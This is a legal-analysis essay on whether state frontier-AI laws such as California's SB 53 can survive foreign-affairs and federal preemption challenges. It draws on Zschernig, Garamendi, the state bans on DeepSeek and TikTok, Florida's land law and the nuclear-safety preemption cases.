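A developer that can't cite a statute or an agreement has to rely on the Supreme Court's decision in *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968). An Oregon resident died without a will in 1962, and the only heirs lived in East Germany. Oregon took such property unless the heirs' country let Americans inherit on equal terms, let them receive money from estates there, and would not confiscate the heirs' inheritance.

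Oregon judges had used these conditions to inquire into communism. In one case they gave little weight to evidence from Czechoslovak officials, because statements by communist governments "do not always comport with the actual facts". In another they accepted a certificate from the Polish ambassador after considering the U.S. government's current attitude toward Poland. Bulgaria complained to the State Department about the treatment of its citizens. The Supreme Court concluded that these cases depended on attitudes toward the Cold War, and that such matters were for the federal government and "not for local probate courts".

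The Court ruled against Oregon without relying on a conflict with any federal statute or policy. It did so even though the Justice Department had told it that the state's rule did not unduly interfere with foreign relations in this case. Lawyers call this dormant foreign-affairs preemption because it applies when the federal government has not acted.

The Court set a limit by refusing to overrule *Clark v. Allen* (1947), in which it had upheld a similar California rule that seemed to require judges only to compare one country's inheritance law with another's. A state law with "some incidental or indirect effect in foreign countries" can therefore survive. The two cases differed largely in how state officials behaved, so a law that is valid when enacted can become vulnerable later because of how officials apply it.

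### The traditional-state-responsibility test

*Zschernig* did not require a conflict between state law and federal policy, while *Garamendi* found one. In a footnote to *Garamendi*, the Court suggested how to reconcile the two cases. If a state takes a position on foreign policy and has no serious claim to be addressing a traditional state responsibility, its law may be invalid even without a conflict. If the state acts within its traditional competence and only incidentally affects foreign relations, it might make sense to require a conflict, and a clearer one where the state's interest is stronger. The Court did not need this test to decide *Garamendi*, but lower courts have adopted it.

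Courts look past the label a state puts on its law. In 2000 California extended the deadline for insurance claims by victims of the Armenian genocide and their heirs. Insurance is a traditional subject of state law, but in *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung* (2012) the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, unanimously struck down the extension. It found that California's real purpose was to help one group of victims of a foreign government, not to regulate insurance. The law also described the Ottoman Empire's actions as genocide, a term Turkey strongly opposed, and would have made judges decide whether particular people had fled persecution. The court did not need to find a conflict with any federal policy.

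California won when the first Trump administration sued over its arrangement with Quebec. Each government caps greenhouse-gas emissions and makes companies hold permits, and the arrangement lets companies use permits from either place. The administration argued in *United States v. California* (2020) that this undermined its withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement and its plans to negotiate a better one. A federal trial judge ruled that hoping to negotiate in the future was not a definite policy that state law could conflict with. He also found that the government had not shown more than an incidental effect on foreign relations. No appeals court ruled on the case, so other judges don't have to follow it, but it shows that even a direct arrangement with a foreign government can survive a challenge.

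A New Jersey case shows how a court can avoid the broad question. The state refused to renew a contract with Kyocera, an office-equipment company that did no business in Russia, because its Japanese parent also owned a distantly related Russian company. In 2023 a federal trial judge ruled for Kyocera because New Jersey's sanctions went much further than the federal ones. In *Federalism and the New National Security* (*Harvard Law Review*, December 2025), Deeks and Eichensehr approve of that reasoning and contrast it with the ruling against Montana's TikTok ban, in which the judge also relied on the broader claim that the state was making foreign policy.

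Under this test, the outcome for SB 53 again depends on how a court describes the law's subject. Protecting people from dangerous products is among the oldest uses of the police power. If a court accepts that description of SB 53, the developer must show a conflict, and at present it has little evidence of one. But the developer would have an advantage it lacks in ordinary cases, because courts often don't apply the presumption against preemption when a state law touches foreign relations. *Crosby* left open whether they should.

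### Whether *Zschernig* is sound

The case for *Zschernig* begins with the fact that foreign governments tend to hold the whole country responsible for what one state does. If an Oregon judge insults Bulgaria, Bulgaria complains to the federal government. Oregon has too little reason to be careful, because the other states share the consequences. James Madison wrote that if the states were to be one country in anything, it should be in their dealings with other countries, and in *United States v. Pink* (1942) the Supreme Court said that the states have no share in power over external affairs. A defender can add that federal silence is sometimes deliberate. The State Department may avoid taking a position because any position would offend someone, and a rule that protected only announced policies would force it to take one.

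Critics reply that judges don't have to guess what would harm foreign relations, because Congress and the President can step in when they need to. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor whose work Deeks and Eichensehr discuss, argued in 1997 that the two branches have adequate means to monitor the states and override them. *Zschernig* shows the problem with such guesses, because the Court found a danger after the Justice Department had told it there was none. In 1986 the department's lawyers read the decision more narrowly, as a call to weigh the intrusion on foreign affairs against the strength of the state's traditional power. They were considering state sanctions against apartheid South Africa, which nineteen states had adopted by that September. The Supreme Court did not rule on such sanctions until *Crosby*, according to the American Society of International Law's *U.S. Supreme Court Knocks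 Down State Burma Law*.

Deeks and Eichensehr add an argument about national security that bears more directly on SB 53. Most of the famous cases concerned states that wanted to condemn or change a foreign government, as Massachusetts did with Burma. More recent state laws on Chinese drones, farmland and apps claim to protect their residents from a threat. The Constitution gives states more of a role in defense than in diplomacy, since it lets them train militias and fight if invaded. Deeks and Eichensehr therefore doubt that courts should ever use dormant preemption against a law that rests on the police power, even one that also involves national security.

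Deeks and Eichensehr also think broad rulings would deprive the country of some useful help from states and cities. In Grand Forks, North Dakota, a Chinese company planned to build an agricultural processing plant near a military base. The federal committee that reviews foreign investments decided it had no jurisdiction. The Air Force then warned that the project was a significant threat to national security, and the city stopped it. States can also make federal officials explain their policies and notice drawbacks they had overlooked. Deeks and Eichensehr want courts to use the narrowest ground that will decide a case, usually a conflict with a particular federal statute.

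They accept that some state laws aimed at China deserve to fail, partly because prejudice seems to have motivated those laws, and they warn that state and local officials can misjudge foreign governments. But they also warn that judges may be tempted to strike down state laws too readily and on overly broad grounds. Federal laws about China and Russia are now so numerous that courts may easily find conflicts, and rivalry with a major power has encouraged broad rulings before.

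The critics have the better argument about a law like SB 53. *Zschernig* reflects a fear that one state will provoke a dispute with a foreign country that harms the whole United States, and a safety duty that applies equally to American and foreign developers is unlikely to do that. But the Supreme Court has never overruled the decision. Trial judges must follow it even if they think it was wrong, so a developer can raise it against any state law with a noticeable effect abroad.

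### The Boulder climate case

The Supreme Court may soon say more. In 2018 the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued the oil companies Exxon Mobil and Suncor over damage that the two local governments blame on climate change. The companies argued, among other defenses, that federal foreign-affairs powers blocked the claims. A Colorado trial judge refused to dismiss the suit, as Courthouse News reports, and the state's supreme court let it continue in May 2025.

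The question before the Supreme Court in *Suncor Energy, Inc. v. Commissioners of Boulder County* (2026) is whether federal law precludes state claims over the effects of "interstate and international greenhouse-gas emissions". The question doesn't mention foreign affairs, but JD Supra's *Supreme Court Grants Certiorari in Boulder Climate Case* notes that the companies raised the issue in their petition and the Court could still consider it. According to Mondaq's *Climate Change and State Authority*, Suncor contends that "foreign-policy principles" bar any claim over emissions from abroad. Pompeo, Baker and colleagues (2026), a group that includes two former secretaries of state and a former national security adviser, support the companies in *Brief of Amici Curiae Senior Foreign Affairs Officials*. But the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Cert Grant in Climate Case* (2026) calls foreign-affairs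 preemption "controversial and mostly moribund".

The justices heard the case on October 5, 2026, and spent much of their time on other matters. Three of them questioned whether the Colorado ruling was final enough for the Court to review, according to National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County*. CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* reports that Justice Brett Kavanaugh repeatedly said four of the Court's decisions since 1972 had already made interstate pollution a matter of federal law. Justice Samuel Alito did not take part, so the Court could split 4–4, which would leave the Colorado ruling in place and set no national precedent. Mondaq expects a decision before July 2027.

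A win for the companies on foreign-affairs grounds would be the biggest boost to developers' constitutional argument since 1968. A win based on the pollution cases would help developers less, because those cases grew out of a long line of federal rulings about smoke and sewage, and there is no such line about software. The Justice Department's lawyer called interstate air pollution "an inherently federal area", and developers would still say the same of a model that people use in every state.

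Those cases might even help California. The companies and the Justice Department say the cases limit a state's power to apply its law to pollution from elsewhere that does damage within its borders. The cases leave more room for the state where the pollution starts. Most of the leading developers are in California, so if a court applied the same distinction to AI, California would be regulating companies at the source. The Illinois and New York laws would be more vulnerable to challenge.

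### Three state rules under these cases

A court applying all of these decisions would first ask whether a state AI law obstructs a federal statute, and then whether it undercuts a presidential agreement or policy that has legal force. If it does neither, the court would ask whether the state is really pursuing a traditional responsibility and whether the law's effects abroad are more than incidental. The answers for SB 53's duties differ a good deal from those for a law aimed at a foreign government.

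The duty to publish a safety framework should survive a foreign-affairs challenge. No federal statute regulates these frameworks, and no agreement with another country reserves them for the federal government. The White House dislikes state AI laws, but a general preference for light regulation at home is much further from diplomacy than the agreement with Germany in *Garamendi* was. The states want to find out whether companies are managing the risks of products that residents use. The duty applies to a large Chinese developer on the same terms as to OpenAI, so California is not passing judgment on China. A developer would object that a published framework could reveal something about its security to foreign spies, but SB 53 lets it redact such details.

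The way California enforces the law could still create a foreign-affairs problem. Suppose a Chinese developer publishes a framework explaining how it protects its model weights. California's attorney general sues, claiming that the promises are worthless because no company in China can refuse a demand from the Communist Party. The judge would have to assess how the Chinese government behaves and whether its officials are telling the truth, as Oregon's judges did with other foreign governments in *Zschernig*. The attorney general would be safer alleging that the company broke a particular promise and proving it from the company's own records.

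The duty to report incidents has a closer connection with foreign governments. If foreign agents stole a model's weights and someone was hurt as a result, the developer would have to tell California, New York and Illinois. Federal officials might be keeping the theft quiet so they could watch the thieves or negotiate with their government. A state official who publicly blamed that government could spoil the effort.

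But the statutes don't require such an announcement. The report is confidential, the developer need not name the attacker, and state officials must leave anything that would compromise national security out of their public summaries. Any harm to diplomacy would come from an official's decision to speak, and a court could address that without striking down the duty to report. Police departments also investigate crimes by foreign agents, and nobody thinks this makes a state's criminal law invalid. The duty to report should also survive, although a federal statute that set up a confidential reporting system for attacks by foreign governments could change that.

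Suppose California forbids developers to supply frontier models to the government of China. Federal export-control law covers some of the same ground, and a developer challenging the ban would first compare it with the Burma sanctions. The ban would prevent the President from delivering on an offer to give China access to a model in exchange for a concession, and he could not threaten to cut off access because California would already have done so.

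California would very probably lose a challenge to the ban even without a federal statute, because the ban singles out one government and regulates a sale abroad, which is not a traditional state responsibility. The state could reply that it was protecting its residents from cyberattacks that China might carry out with the model. Deeks and Eichensehr would take that purpose seriously, but they would also ask whether the state had treated similar threats alike. A law that ignored Russia and Iran would look more like a judgment on China than a safety measure.

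Rewriting the ban as a purchasing rule wouldn't make it valid. If California refused to buy AI from any company that supplied the Chinese government, it would be doing almost exactly what Massachusetts did. California would have a much better chance with a rule requiring developers to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks before supplying it to anyone. That rule would affect foreign governments only as customers, though it could still face objections about interstate and foreign trade.

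### The US–China AI dialogue

The closest thing to a foreign policy on catastrophic AI risk is the dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026. Axios reported that the announcement included a channel for communicating about AI incidents. A developer could argue that state rules on incidents interfere with these talks, much as California's insurance law interfered with President Clinton's talks.

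The argument is weak for now, because an agreement to talk does not settle what developers should do. The insurers in *Garamendi* could identify a particular arrangement that California was undermining. A developer would have to show that SB 53 undermines whatever the two governments may later agree on, and the judge in the Quebec case rejected that kind of argument. In *Crosby*, the Court protected the President's ability to bargain with other countries over Burma, but Congress had told him to bargain and had given him sanctions to use. Congress has not enacted a similar scheme for frontier AI, so *Crosby* is of limited help to the developer.

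The state duties also seem unlikely to interfere with diplomacy. American officials can discuss an incident with China whether or not the developer has reported it to California, and they might learn of it sooner if California passed the report on.

That could change if the talks produced something more definite. Suppose the two governments agreed to tell each other about serious incidents in confidence, and the United States promised that no American authority would publish the details. SB 53 could probably operate alongside such an agreement, because its reports are already confidential. A state law requiring developers to publish full incident reports would conflict with it. If the agreement instead made a joint technical body the only place where developers had to explain their safety tests, California's framework duty would look much more like its Holocaust insurance law.

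The legal form of an international agreement would matter as much as its content. A treaty that creates enforceable rules, or a statute carrying out an agreement, would override state law under the Supremacy Clause. If the President made the agreement alone, a court would have to choose between *Garamendi* and *Medellín*, and presidents have no long history of using such agreements to set safety rules for American companies.

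The administration could strengthen a developer's case by telling the court that SB 53 was damaging the talks. In *Crosby*, the Supreme Court accepted the executive branch's statements, together with protests from foreign governments, as evidence of real harm. Deeks and Eichensehr would give more weight to statements that describe a specific harm than to those that warn of a possible one. A statement that Chinese negotiators had withdrawn a proposal because of California's law would therefore count for much more than a general objection to fifty states having their own AI policies.

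## State bans on Chinese AI applications

At least nine states, under governors of both parties, have banned Chinese AI applications from government equipment, and the governors have openly cited national security. Most of the bans followed the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a model in January 2025. The Conference Board's *State and Federal Governments Move to Ban DeepSeek on Government Devices* reports that the model matched some leading American systems with a fraction of the computing power, and that DeepSeek stores the data it collects on servers in China.

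### What the states have banned

Texas imposed the first ban on January 31, 2025, when Governor Greg Abbott added DeepSeek and five other apps to a list of technologies that state employees and contractors may not use on state devices or on personal devices they use for work. In *Governor Abbott Announces Ban On Chinese AI, Social Media Apps* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2025), he said the Chinese Communist Party would otherwise "infiltrate our state's critical infrastructure". A year later he added 26 more names after the state's cybersecurity agency assessed the threat. The additions in *Governor Abbott Updates Texas' Prohibited Technologies List* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) include the AI developers Alibaba, Baidu, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, the television maker TCL, and the clothing retailer Shein.

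In February 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul barred DeepSeek from New York's government devices and networks. Her office cited foreign surveillance, censorship, and the theft of user data and technology secrets, as Quinlan reports in *New York State government bans Chinese AI app DeepSeek*.

Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, gave more detailed reasons the same month in his order, *Banning the Use of DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence on State Government Technology* (Office of the Governor of Virginia, 2025). The order cites reports that the app contained code able to send login details to China Mobile, a state-owned company. It also cites a DeepSeek database that had exposed more than a million lines of sensitive information, and tests by the networking company Cisco in which the model failed to block harmful prompts. This last complaint is about the model's safety and would be just as serious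 if an American company had built the model.

BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek* also names Iowa, Tennessee, Alabama, South Dakota, Arkansas and Georgia. With the first three, that makes nine states, though the true number may be higher. Government Technology reports that more than half of state governments had earlier banned TikTok from their devices.

Some states also restrict which companies they contract with. A 2023 Florida law forbids the state government to contract with companies that China owns or controls if the contract would give the companies access to people's identifying information. Florida could not hire such a company to run a chatbot for benefit claims, for example, even if no state employee installed its app.

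These measures barely affect private users. Virginia's order bars everyone from using DeepSeek over the state's wireless networks, which on its face includes students at public universities. But according to *Executive Order Bans the Use of DeepSeek* (Bryan, 2025), James Madison University told its staff that the order didn't cover students and that the university would not block the app. *DeepSeek AI SUNY & state ban* (Zamer, 2026) explains that New York's ban did not formally extend to the state university system, but the University at Buffalo still forbids students to use DeepSeek on its networks. Students there can still use the app over a mobile connection.

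Federal officials have encouraged the device bans. In March 2025, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, urged governors to ban DeepSeek from government equipment, and Commerce Department bureaus banned it from their own, according to Fidelity's *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say*. StateTech's *These States Have Banned DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the representatives wrote to 47 governors, presumably leaving out the three who had already banned it. The White House's 2026 framework would also let states control their own AI purchases.

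### Why a state can choose its own software

A state that bans DeepSeek from its own phones is acting as an employer and a customer. Private companies give their staff similar instructions, and a Texan who works for one of them can still use DeepSeek at home. Banning it for everyone would be regulation, so the ban would have to survive the preemption and trade arguments that developers make against SB 53.

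In trade cases, courts call this difference the market-participant doctrine. In *Reeves v. Stake* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the dormant Commerce Clause does not stop a state from choosing its customers when it sells its own goods. During a cement shortage, a plant owned by South Dakota had served the state's residents first and left a Wyoming concrete maker without supplies. South Dakota would almost certainly have violated the clause if it had ordered private plants to do the same.

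The doctrine doesn't resolve every constitutional objection, such as those based on public employees' free-speech rights. But a federal judge in Texas dismissed a free-speech challenge to Abbott's order keeping TikTok off state devices, an outcome Chan (2024) contrasts with TikTok's victory over Montana.

The market-participant doctrine also may not protect a state that uses its purchases to influence what other people do. Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had broken federal labor law three times in five years. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), a unanimous Supreme Court held that federal labor law preempted the policy, because Wisconsin was punishing companies for conduct unrelated to its purchases. The Court cited *Gould* when it ruled against Massachusetts in *Crosby*, the Burma case. The appeals court in *Crosby* had doubted that the doctrine applies as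 strongly to foreign trade as to trade among the states. By contrast, Maryland's highest court in 1989 let Baltimore's pension funds sell their investments in companies doing business in South Africa.

The device bans are legally safe under this distinction because they protect the state's own data and networks. Florida's contracting rule is also fairly safe, since it applies only where a supplier would see personal information. Abbott's separate order that Texas agencies divest from China is easier to challenge. Selling shares in a Chinese company doesn't secure state computers, so Texas would have to defend the order as protecting public money. Texas would have an even weaker case if it refused to buy laptops from an American manufacturer because the manufacturer's Singapore office used DeepSeek. Like Massachusetts, it would be using public contracts to change a company's behavior abroad.

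A state would also need a different reason to ban DeepSeek's models when another company runs them. DeepSeek releases the weights of its models, so an American company can run one on servers in Ohio without sending anything to China. A Virginia official could still object that the model is too easy to misuse, but could not object that China Mobile might receive the user's password.

### Montana's TikTok ban

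Montana tried to protect everyone in the state with a 2023 law, SB 419, that banned TikTok from operating there. The law set a penalty of $10,000 for each time a user opened the app or an app store offered it. TikTok roughly estimated that more than 380,000 people in Montana used the app. The law would not punish these users, and it would become void if TikTok's Chinese parent sold the app to a company based in a country that the federal government does not list as a foreign adversary.

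TikTok and several of its users sued. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana's *Alario v. Knudsen* (2023), Judge Donald Molloy blocked the law a month before it was due to take effect. He found the challengers likely to win on several grounds:

- **Free speech.** The law closed a place where people spoke, and Montana offered no evidence that closing it would protect their data. Other social media companies collect similar data, and China could buy information from brokers.
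- **Foreign affairs.** Molloy applied the test from *Movsesian*, the Armenian genocide case, and found that Montana was trying to make its own policy toward China.
- **Conflict with a federal statute.** TikTok's parent was negotiating with the federal committee that reviews foreign investments, and a state ban would interfere with those talks.
- **Trade.** Montana had not shown benefits that justified the burden on interstate commerce, and the law openly discriminated against commerce with China.

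Molloy rejected two other arguments. He did not think the ban was likely to be a prior restraint, a rule that blocks speech in advance, because users could post on other platforms. He also did not think it was likely to conflict with the federal statute on economic emergencies.

The state described SB 419 as consumer protection, but its attorney general, Austin Knudsen, had told legislators that China saw war with the United States as inevitable and was using TikTok as "an initial salvo". The same legislature had passed a general data-privacy law, which made it harder to believe that Montana needed to single out one Chinese-owned app to protect consumers' privacy. Neither side challenged the governor's separate ban on TikTok on state computers.

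No higher court reviewed the decision. Montana appealed, but in 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's parent to sell the app or face a nationwide ban. The Missoula Current reports that both sides then asked the Ninth Circuit to pause the case, because a ruling on the federal law would clarify whether that law preempted Montana's. In January 2026 TikTok moved its American business into a joint venture in which its Chinese parent kept a minority share. The parties agreed that this made SB 419 void and dropped the case the following month, according to KPAX's *Montana's TikTok ban is officially over, although it was never enforced* (2026). *Alario* is therefore a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, which other courts may find persuasive but do not have to follow.

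### Florida's land law

Florida has done better in court with a law that also names China. SB 264, the 2023 act that contains the contracting rule, bars people whose permanent home is in China from buying Florida land unless they are American citizens or lawful permanent residents, though someone with a non-tourist visa or asylum may buy one home on up to two acres, at least five miles from any military installation. People from China who already own land must register it, and every buyer in Florida must swear that the purchase complies with the act.

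In February 2024 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, temporarily blocked the state from enforcing its law prohibiting foreign ownership against two Chinese citizens. The court thought the federal statute on reviewing foreign investments probably preempted the law, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *US Circuit Court Finds that Florida Law Prohibiting Foreign Ownership of US* (2024).

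The court changed course in November 2025. Luck (2025), writing for two of the three judges in *Shen v. Commissioner, Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services*, concluded that none of the plaintiffs could challenge the purchase ban because they lived in Florida and meant to stay, so the ban did not apply to them. The court therefore did not decide whether the ban was valid. It left the registration and affidavit rules in force, and the National Agricultural Law Center reports that the court found the plaintiffs unlikely to succeed on their constitutional or preemption claims.

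Luck relied heavily on *Terrace v. Thompson* (1923), in which the Supreme Court let Washington State enforce a law that in practice kept Asian immigrants from owning land. He acknowledged that the Supreme Court might soon overrule that decision but said lower courts had to follow it until then. Judge Charles Wilson dissented, calling Florida's law part of "a modern resurgence of 'alien land laws'", as WUSF (2025) reports.

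Montana and Florida both pointed out that the federal government already lists China as a foreign adversary. Molloy thought that repeating the label did not entitle Montana to its own China policy. Luck accepted the label as a reason for Florida's registration rule, but he was deciding whether the rule was rational under the Equal Protection Clause, which is a much easier test to pass. Florida also had the advantage of regulating land, which states have always controlled. At least 29 states restrict foreign ownership of land in some way, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *No Injunction Against Florida Alien Ownership Law*. A state that banned DeepSeek for everyone would have no precedent like *Terrace* and would also face the free-speech objection.

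### Consistency

The best explanation for why Abbott, Hochul and Youngkin could issue their bans is that they were managing state property and staff. The distinction between that and regulation is legally sound. But if a state may respond to a national-security threat from AI as a customer, the Constitution doesn't close the whole subject to the states. A developer challenging SB 53 would have to show why regulation in particular is forbidden, and that argument would again depend on precedents such as *Zschernig* and *Garamendi*.

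The argument that the bans are acceptable because they support federal policy is less convincing. That defense failed in *Crosby*, and a letter from two members of Congress cannot give a state authority that the Constitution denies it. The letter is also hard to reconcile with the argument that states can't judge these threats without classified intelligence, since Gottheimer and LaHood asked governors to act, and Youngkin justified his order with published research. A supporter of federal control can reply that if Youngkin was wrong, only people using Virginia's devices and networks lose access to an app. That is a fair reason to treat device bans differently from a rule on which models a company may release, but a weaker reason to treat them differently from a disclosure duty, which doesn't restrict access to any model.

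People who defend SB 53 but dislike the device bans have a similar problem. They can argue that a ban is unwise because it's crude to judge software by its country of origin, or because Texas should publish the evidence behind its 26 additions. But they can't also argue that national security is none of a state's business, because a developer would use the same argument against SB 53. Objecting to Florida's land law because it discriminates against Chinese people doesn't raise this problem, since the right to equal treatment limits the federal government too.

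One can also consistently defend SB 53 and oppose Montana's ban, which named one company because of its connection to China. But developers could quote *Alario* against California. Molloy wrote that stopping a perceived national-security threat "cannot serve as an important state interest", citing *Hines*, the case about registering foreigners. Read literally, that statement would apply to much of SB 53.

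Molloy took a narrower view elsewhere in the opinion, accepting that a state could pass a law against terrorism to protect its people from violence, even though terrorism may involve foreigners. Montana had compared its ban to such a law, but he rejected the comparison because SB 419 was aimed at a particular country. A duty to report that a model has helped someone make a biological weapon is much closer to the terrorism law, since the danger to Californians is the same whether the person is in Fresno or abroad.

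A state that wants to protect private users from the risks its governor sees in DeepSeek could apply the same approach to data. It could require every chatbot company, American or foreign, to disclose where it stores conversations and who can obtain them. DeepSeek would then have to tell users about its servers in China.

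## Nuclear regulation as a precedent for federal exclusivity

States can respond to some national-security threats, but they mostly can't regulate the safety of nuclear power. A state may not set its own radiation limits for a nuclear power plant, even if a leak would harm its residents and the operator could easily meet the stricter limit. Nuclear safety is therefore the best precedent for giving the federal government sole control over frontier AI. But Congress created that exclusive authority through statutes passed between 1946 and 1959, and the courts have found limits to it.

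### From federal ownership to federal licensing

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the federal government owned all fissionable material, such as enriched uranium, and all the plants that produced it. A new agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), held them on its behalf. As the Eighth Circuit explained in *Northern States Power Company v. State of Minnesota* (1971), Congress was mainly concerned with defense, because most uses of atomic energy were military.

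The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors if they obtained a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Companies also needed the agency's permission to receive, possess or use nuclear material. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983) that on these subjects "no role was left for the States". States continued to decide, as they had for decades, whether a region needed another power plant and what the electricity should cost. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave its licensing work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

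The federal government initially owned the whole nuclear industry and then admitted private companies on its own terms. Congress therefore had no established state system of reactor regulation to displace, whereas in most industries it has to displace existing state rules.

### Section 274 and the agreement states

In 1959 Congress added section 274 to the Atomic Energy Act, which lets a state take over the regulation of some nuclear materials by agreement. According to the NRC's *Agreement State Program*, the governor and the commission's chairman sign the agreement. It can cover radioisotopes, uranium and thorium, as well as amounts of reactor or bomb fuel too small to sustain a chain reaction. The NRC keeps control of reactors.

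The congressional committee behind the amendment thought radioisotopes were suitable for state regulation because their hazards were "local and limited" and resembled those of X-ray machines, which states already regulated. It did not want two regulators for the same material, so either the AEC or the state would license a user. A state's program had to be compatible with the federal one.

Connecticut became the 40th agreement state in September 2025 and took over 104 licences, while the NRC kept authority over the state's two Millstone reactors, according to Nuclear News' *Connecticut signs agreement with NRC for handling of nuclear material* (2025). Indiana applied to become the 41st in May 2026, as ExchangeMonitor reported in *Indiana sets out to become an NRC agreement state* (2026). Most states therefore regulate some aspects of nuclear safety, but only because Congress allowed the NRC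 to hand over that authority.

### Minnesota's stricter limits

In May 1969, Minnesota's pollution agency issued a waste permit for a reactor that Northern States Power was building at Monticello. The permit set much tighter limits on radioactive discharges than the Atomic Energy Commission did. The company could have obeyed both sets of limits, and the Atomic Energy Act did not expressly say that federal authority was exclusive. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, nevertheless ruled 2–1 that Minnesota had no power to set its own limits.

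The majority thought that section 274 would make little sense if states could already regulate radiation without an agreement. It also relied on the committee's rejection of dual regulation and on the extent of the AEC's licensing system. Congress had told the AEC to balance safety against the growth of the industry, and a state that set stricter limits could upset that balance.

Judge Van Oosterhout dissented because Congress had known that the extent of preemption was unsettled and had not resolved it. At a hearing in 1959, a lawyer for the congressional committee asked whether the bill should settle the status of Minnesota's regulations, and a lawyer for the AEC preferred to leave the exact extent of preemption to the courts. Van Oosterhout thought that if Congress wanted to exclude the states, it should have said so plainly.

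The Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in 1972 without an opinion, so it upheld the result but did not adopt the reasoning. In *Pacific Gas*, it went further and said that the federal government had occupied the whole field of nuclear safety, except for the limited powers Congress had expressly given the states.

The Minnesota case helps supporters of exclusive federal authority because it shows that Congress can exclude the states without an express preemption clause. It is much less useful to a developer challenging SB 53, because the judges inferred the exclusion from a detailed federal licensing system and could compare Minnesota's discharge limits with the AEC's.

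### What the states could still do

In 1976, California barred new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to permanently dispose of high-level nuclear waste. Two utilities sued, arguing that the ban was really about safety.

In *Pacific Gas*, all nine justices let California's ban stand. The Court agreed that the state could not ban plants on safety grounds. But California said its concern was economic. Without permanent disposal, reactors could run out of storage space for used fuel and have to shut down, leaving customers with an expensive and unreliable source of power. States had traditionally decided which power plants made economic sense. Since the federal agency did not make such decisions, the Court found it "almost inconceivable" that Congress would have left nobody to make them.

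States could also award damages for radiation injuries. Karen Silkwood worked in a laboratory at Kerr-McGee's plutonium plant in Oklahoma. In November 1974, monitors repeatedly found plutonium on her, and inspectors then found it in her apartment. Six days later, she died in an unrelated car accident. Her father sued under Oklahoma law, and a jury awarded $505,000 for the contamination and $10 million in punitive damages to punish the company and deter others.

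Kerr-McGee argued that punishing it for unsafe conduct was a form of safety regulation. The federal investigation had found only one violation, a failure to record the dates of two urine samples, but other evidence at the trial suggested that the plant had not always followed federal rules. An appeals court threw out the $10 million in punitive damages. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee Corp* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that federal law did not preempt the punitive damages, but left the company free to argue in the lower court that the amount was too high.

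The majority relied heavily on the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress had passed in 1957 because companies feared that lawsuits over a nuclear accident could bankrupt them. The act allowed the AEC to require reactor operators to obtain up to $60 million of private insurance. The government would pay the next $500 million, and the act capped total liability for one accident at $560 million. Congress left state law to determine who was liable. In 1966 it considered replacing state claims with a federal one but decided not to.

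The Court admitted a "tension" between giving a federal agency exclusive control of safety and letting state juries punish unsafe conduct, but concluded that Congress had chosen to accept it. In his dissent, Justice Harry Blackmun called the result a paradox, because Congress had excluded state regulators when it doubted their technical expertise, yet a jury with no expertise could now impose a large penalty on a company for not taking precautions the jury thought necessary.

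Vera English, a laboratory technician at a General Electric nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina, complained that colleagues were not cleaning up radioactive spills. To prove it, she marked a contaminated table with red tape and left it, and days later it was still dirty. General Electric disciplined and eventually dismissed her. She missed the 30-day deadline for a federal whistleblower complaint, so she sued under state law for severe emotional distress.

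In *English v. General Electric* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously let a whistleblower's state-law claim against her employer proceed. The Court said a state law falls within the field reserved to the federal government only if it has a "direct and substantial effect" on decisions about radiological safety. Without that limit, federal law would displace even a state's minimum wage at nuclear plants, since higher wages might leave less money for safety. English's claim might discourage companies from punishing whistleblowers, but the Court found its effect on safety decisions too indirect.

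### The role of a legislature's motive

After *Pacific Gas*, a state's reasons for passing a law could determine whether it was valid. California could ban new nuclear plants to protect customers from high costs but could not do so to protect them from radiation. This rule seems to reward legislatures for choosing their words carefully. California had evidence for its economic explanation, including a legislative committee's report that the waste problem was "largely economic", but it passed the ban as an alternative to a ballot measure whose text mentioned harm to the state's land and people.

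The Court declined to investigate the legislators' motives further, because legislators often vote for the same bill for different reasons, and a state that disliked nuclear power could block plants one at a time on economic grounds anyway. If states misused that authority, Congress could take it away.

A state law's purpose still matters when the law concerns something the NRC regulates. In *Nielson v. Private Fuel Storage*, the Justice Department defended rulings against Utah laws aimed at a proposed storage site for used nuclear fuel. It told the Supreme Court that the Atomic Energy Act preempts a state law if the law's purpose is to protect against radiation hazards or if the law directly and substantially affects nuclear safety decisions.

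A dispute over the country's largest uranium deposit, in Virginia, made the limits of this test clearer. A company wanted to mine the deposit, but the state had banned uranium mining in 1983. According to SCOTUSblog, everyone in the case agreed that states may regulate mining on private land. But the NRC alone regulates the radiological safety of milling the ore and storing the waste, and the company argued that Virginia had banned mining because it feared those later stages.

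In *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining 6–3. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for three justices, thought courts should usually look at what a state law does and avoid searching for hidden motives. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, also writing for three, agreed that Virginia's motive was irrelevant because federal law did not regulate private uranium mining, but thought Gorsuch had said more about motive than the case required. In *Virginia's Moratorium on Uranium Mining Is Not Pre-empted*, Hammond (2019) concluded that the Court had not made clear when a legislature's purpose matters.

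SB 53 would do badly under a test of motive, because California wrote the law to reduce catastrophic risk and could not plausibly claim that it was about electricity prices. But a safety motive counts against a state law only where federal law has taken over the regulation of safety. All six justices in the majority agreed that Virginia could act where the NRC had no authority, even though mining leads directly to activities that the NRC controls.

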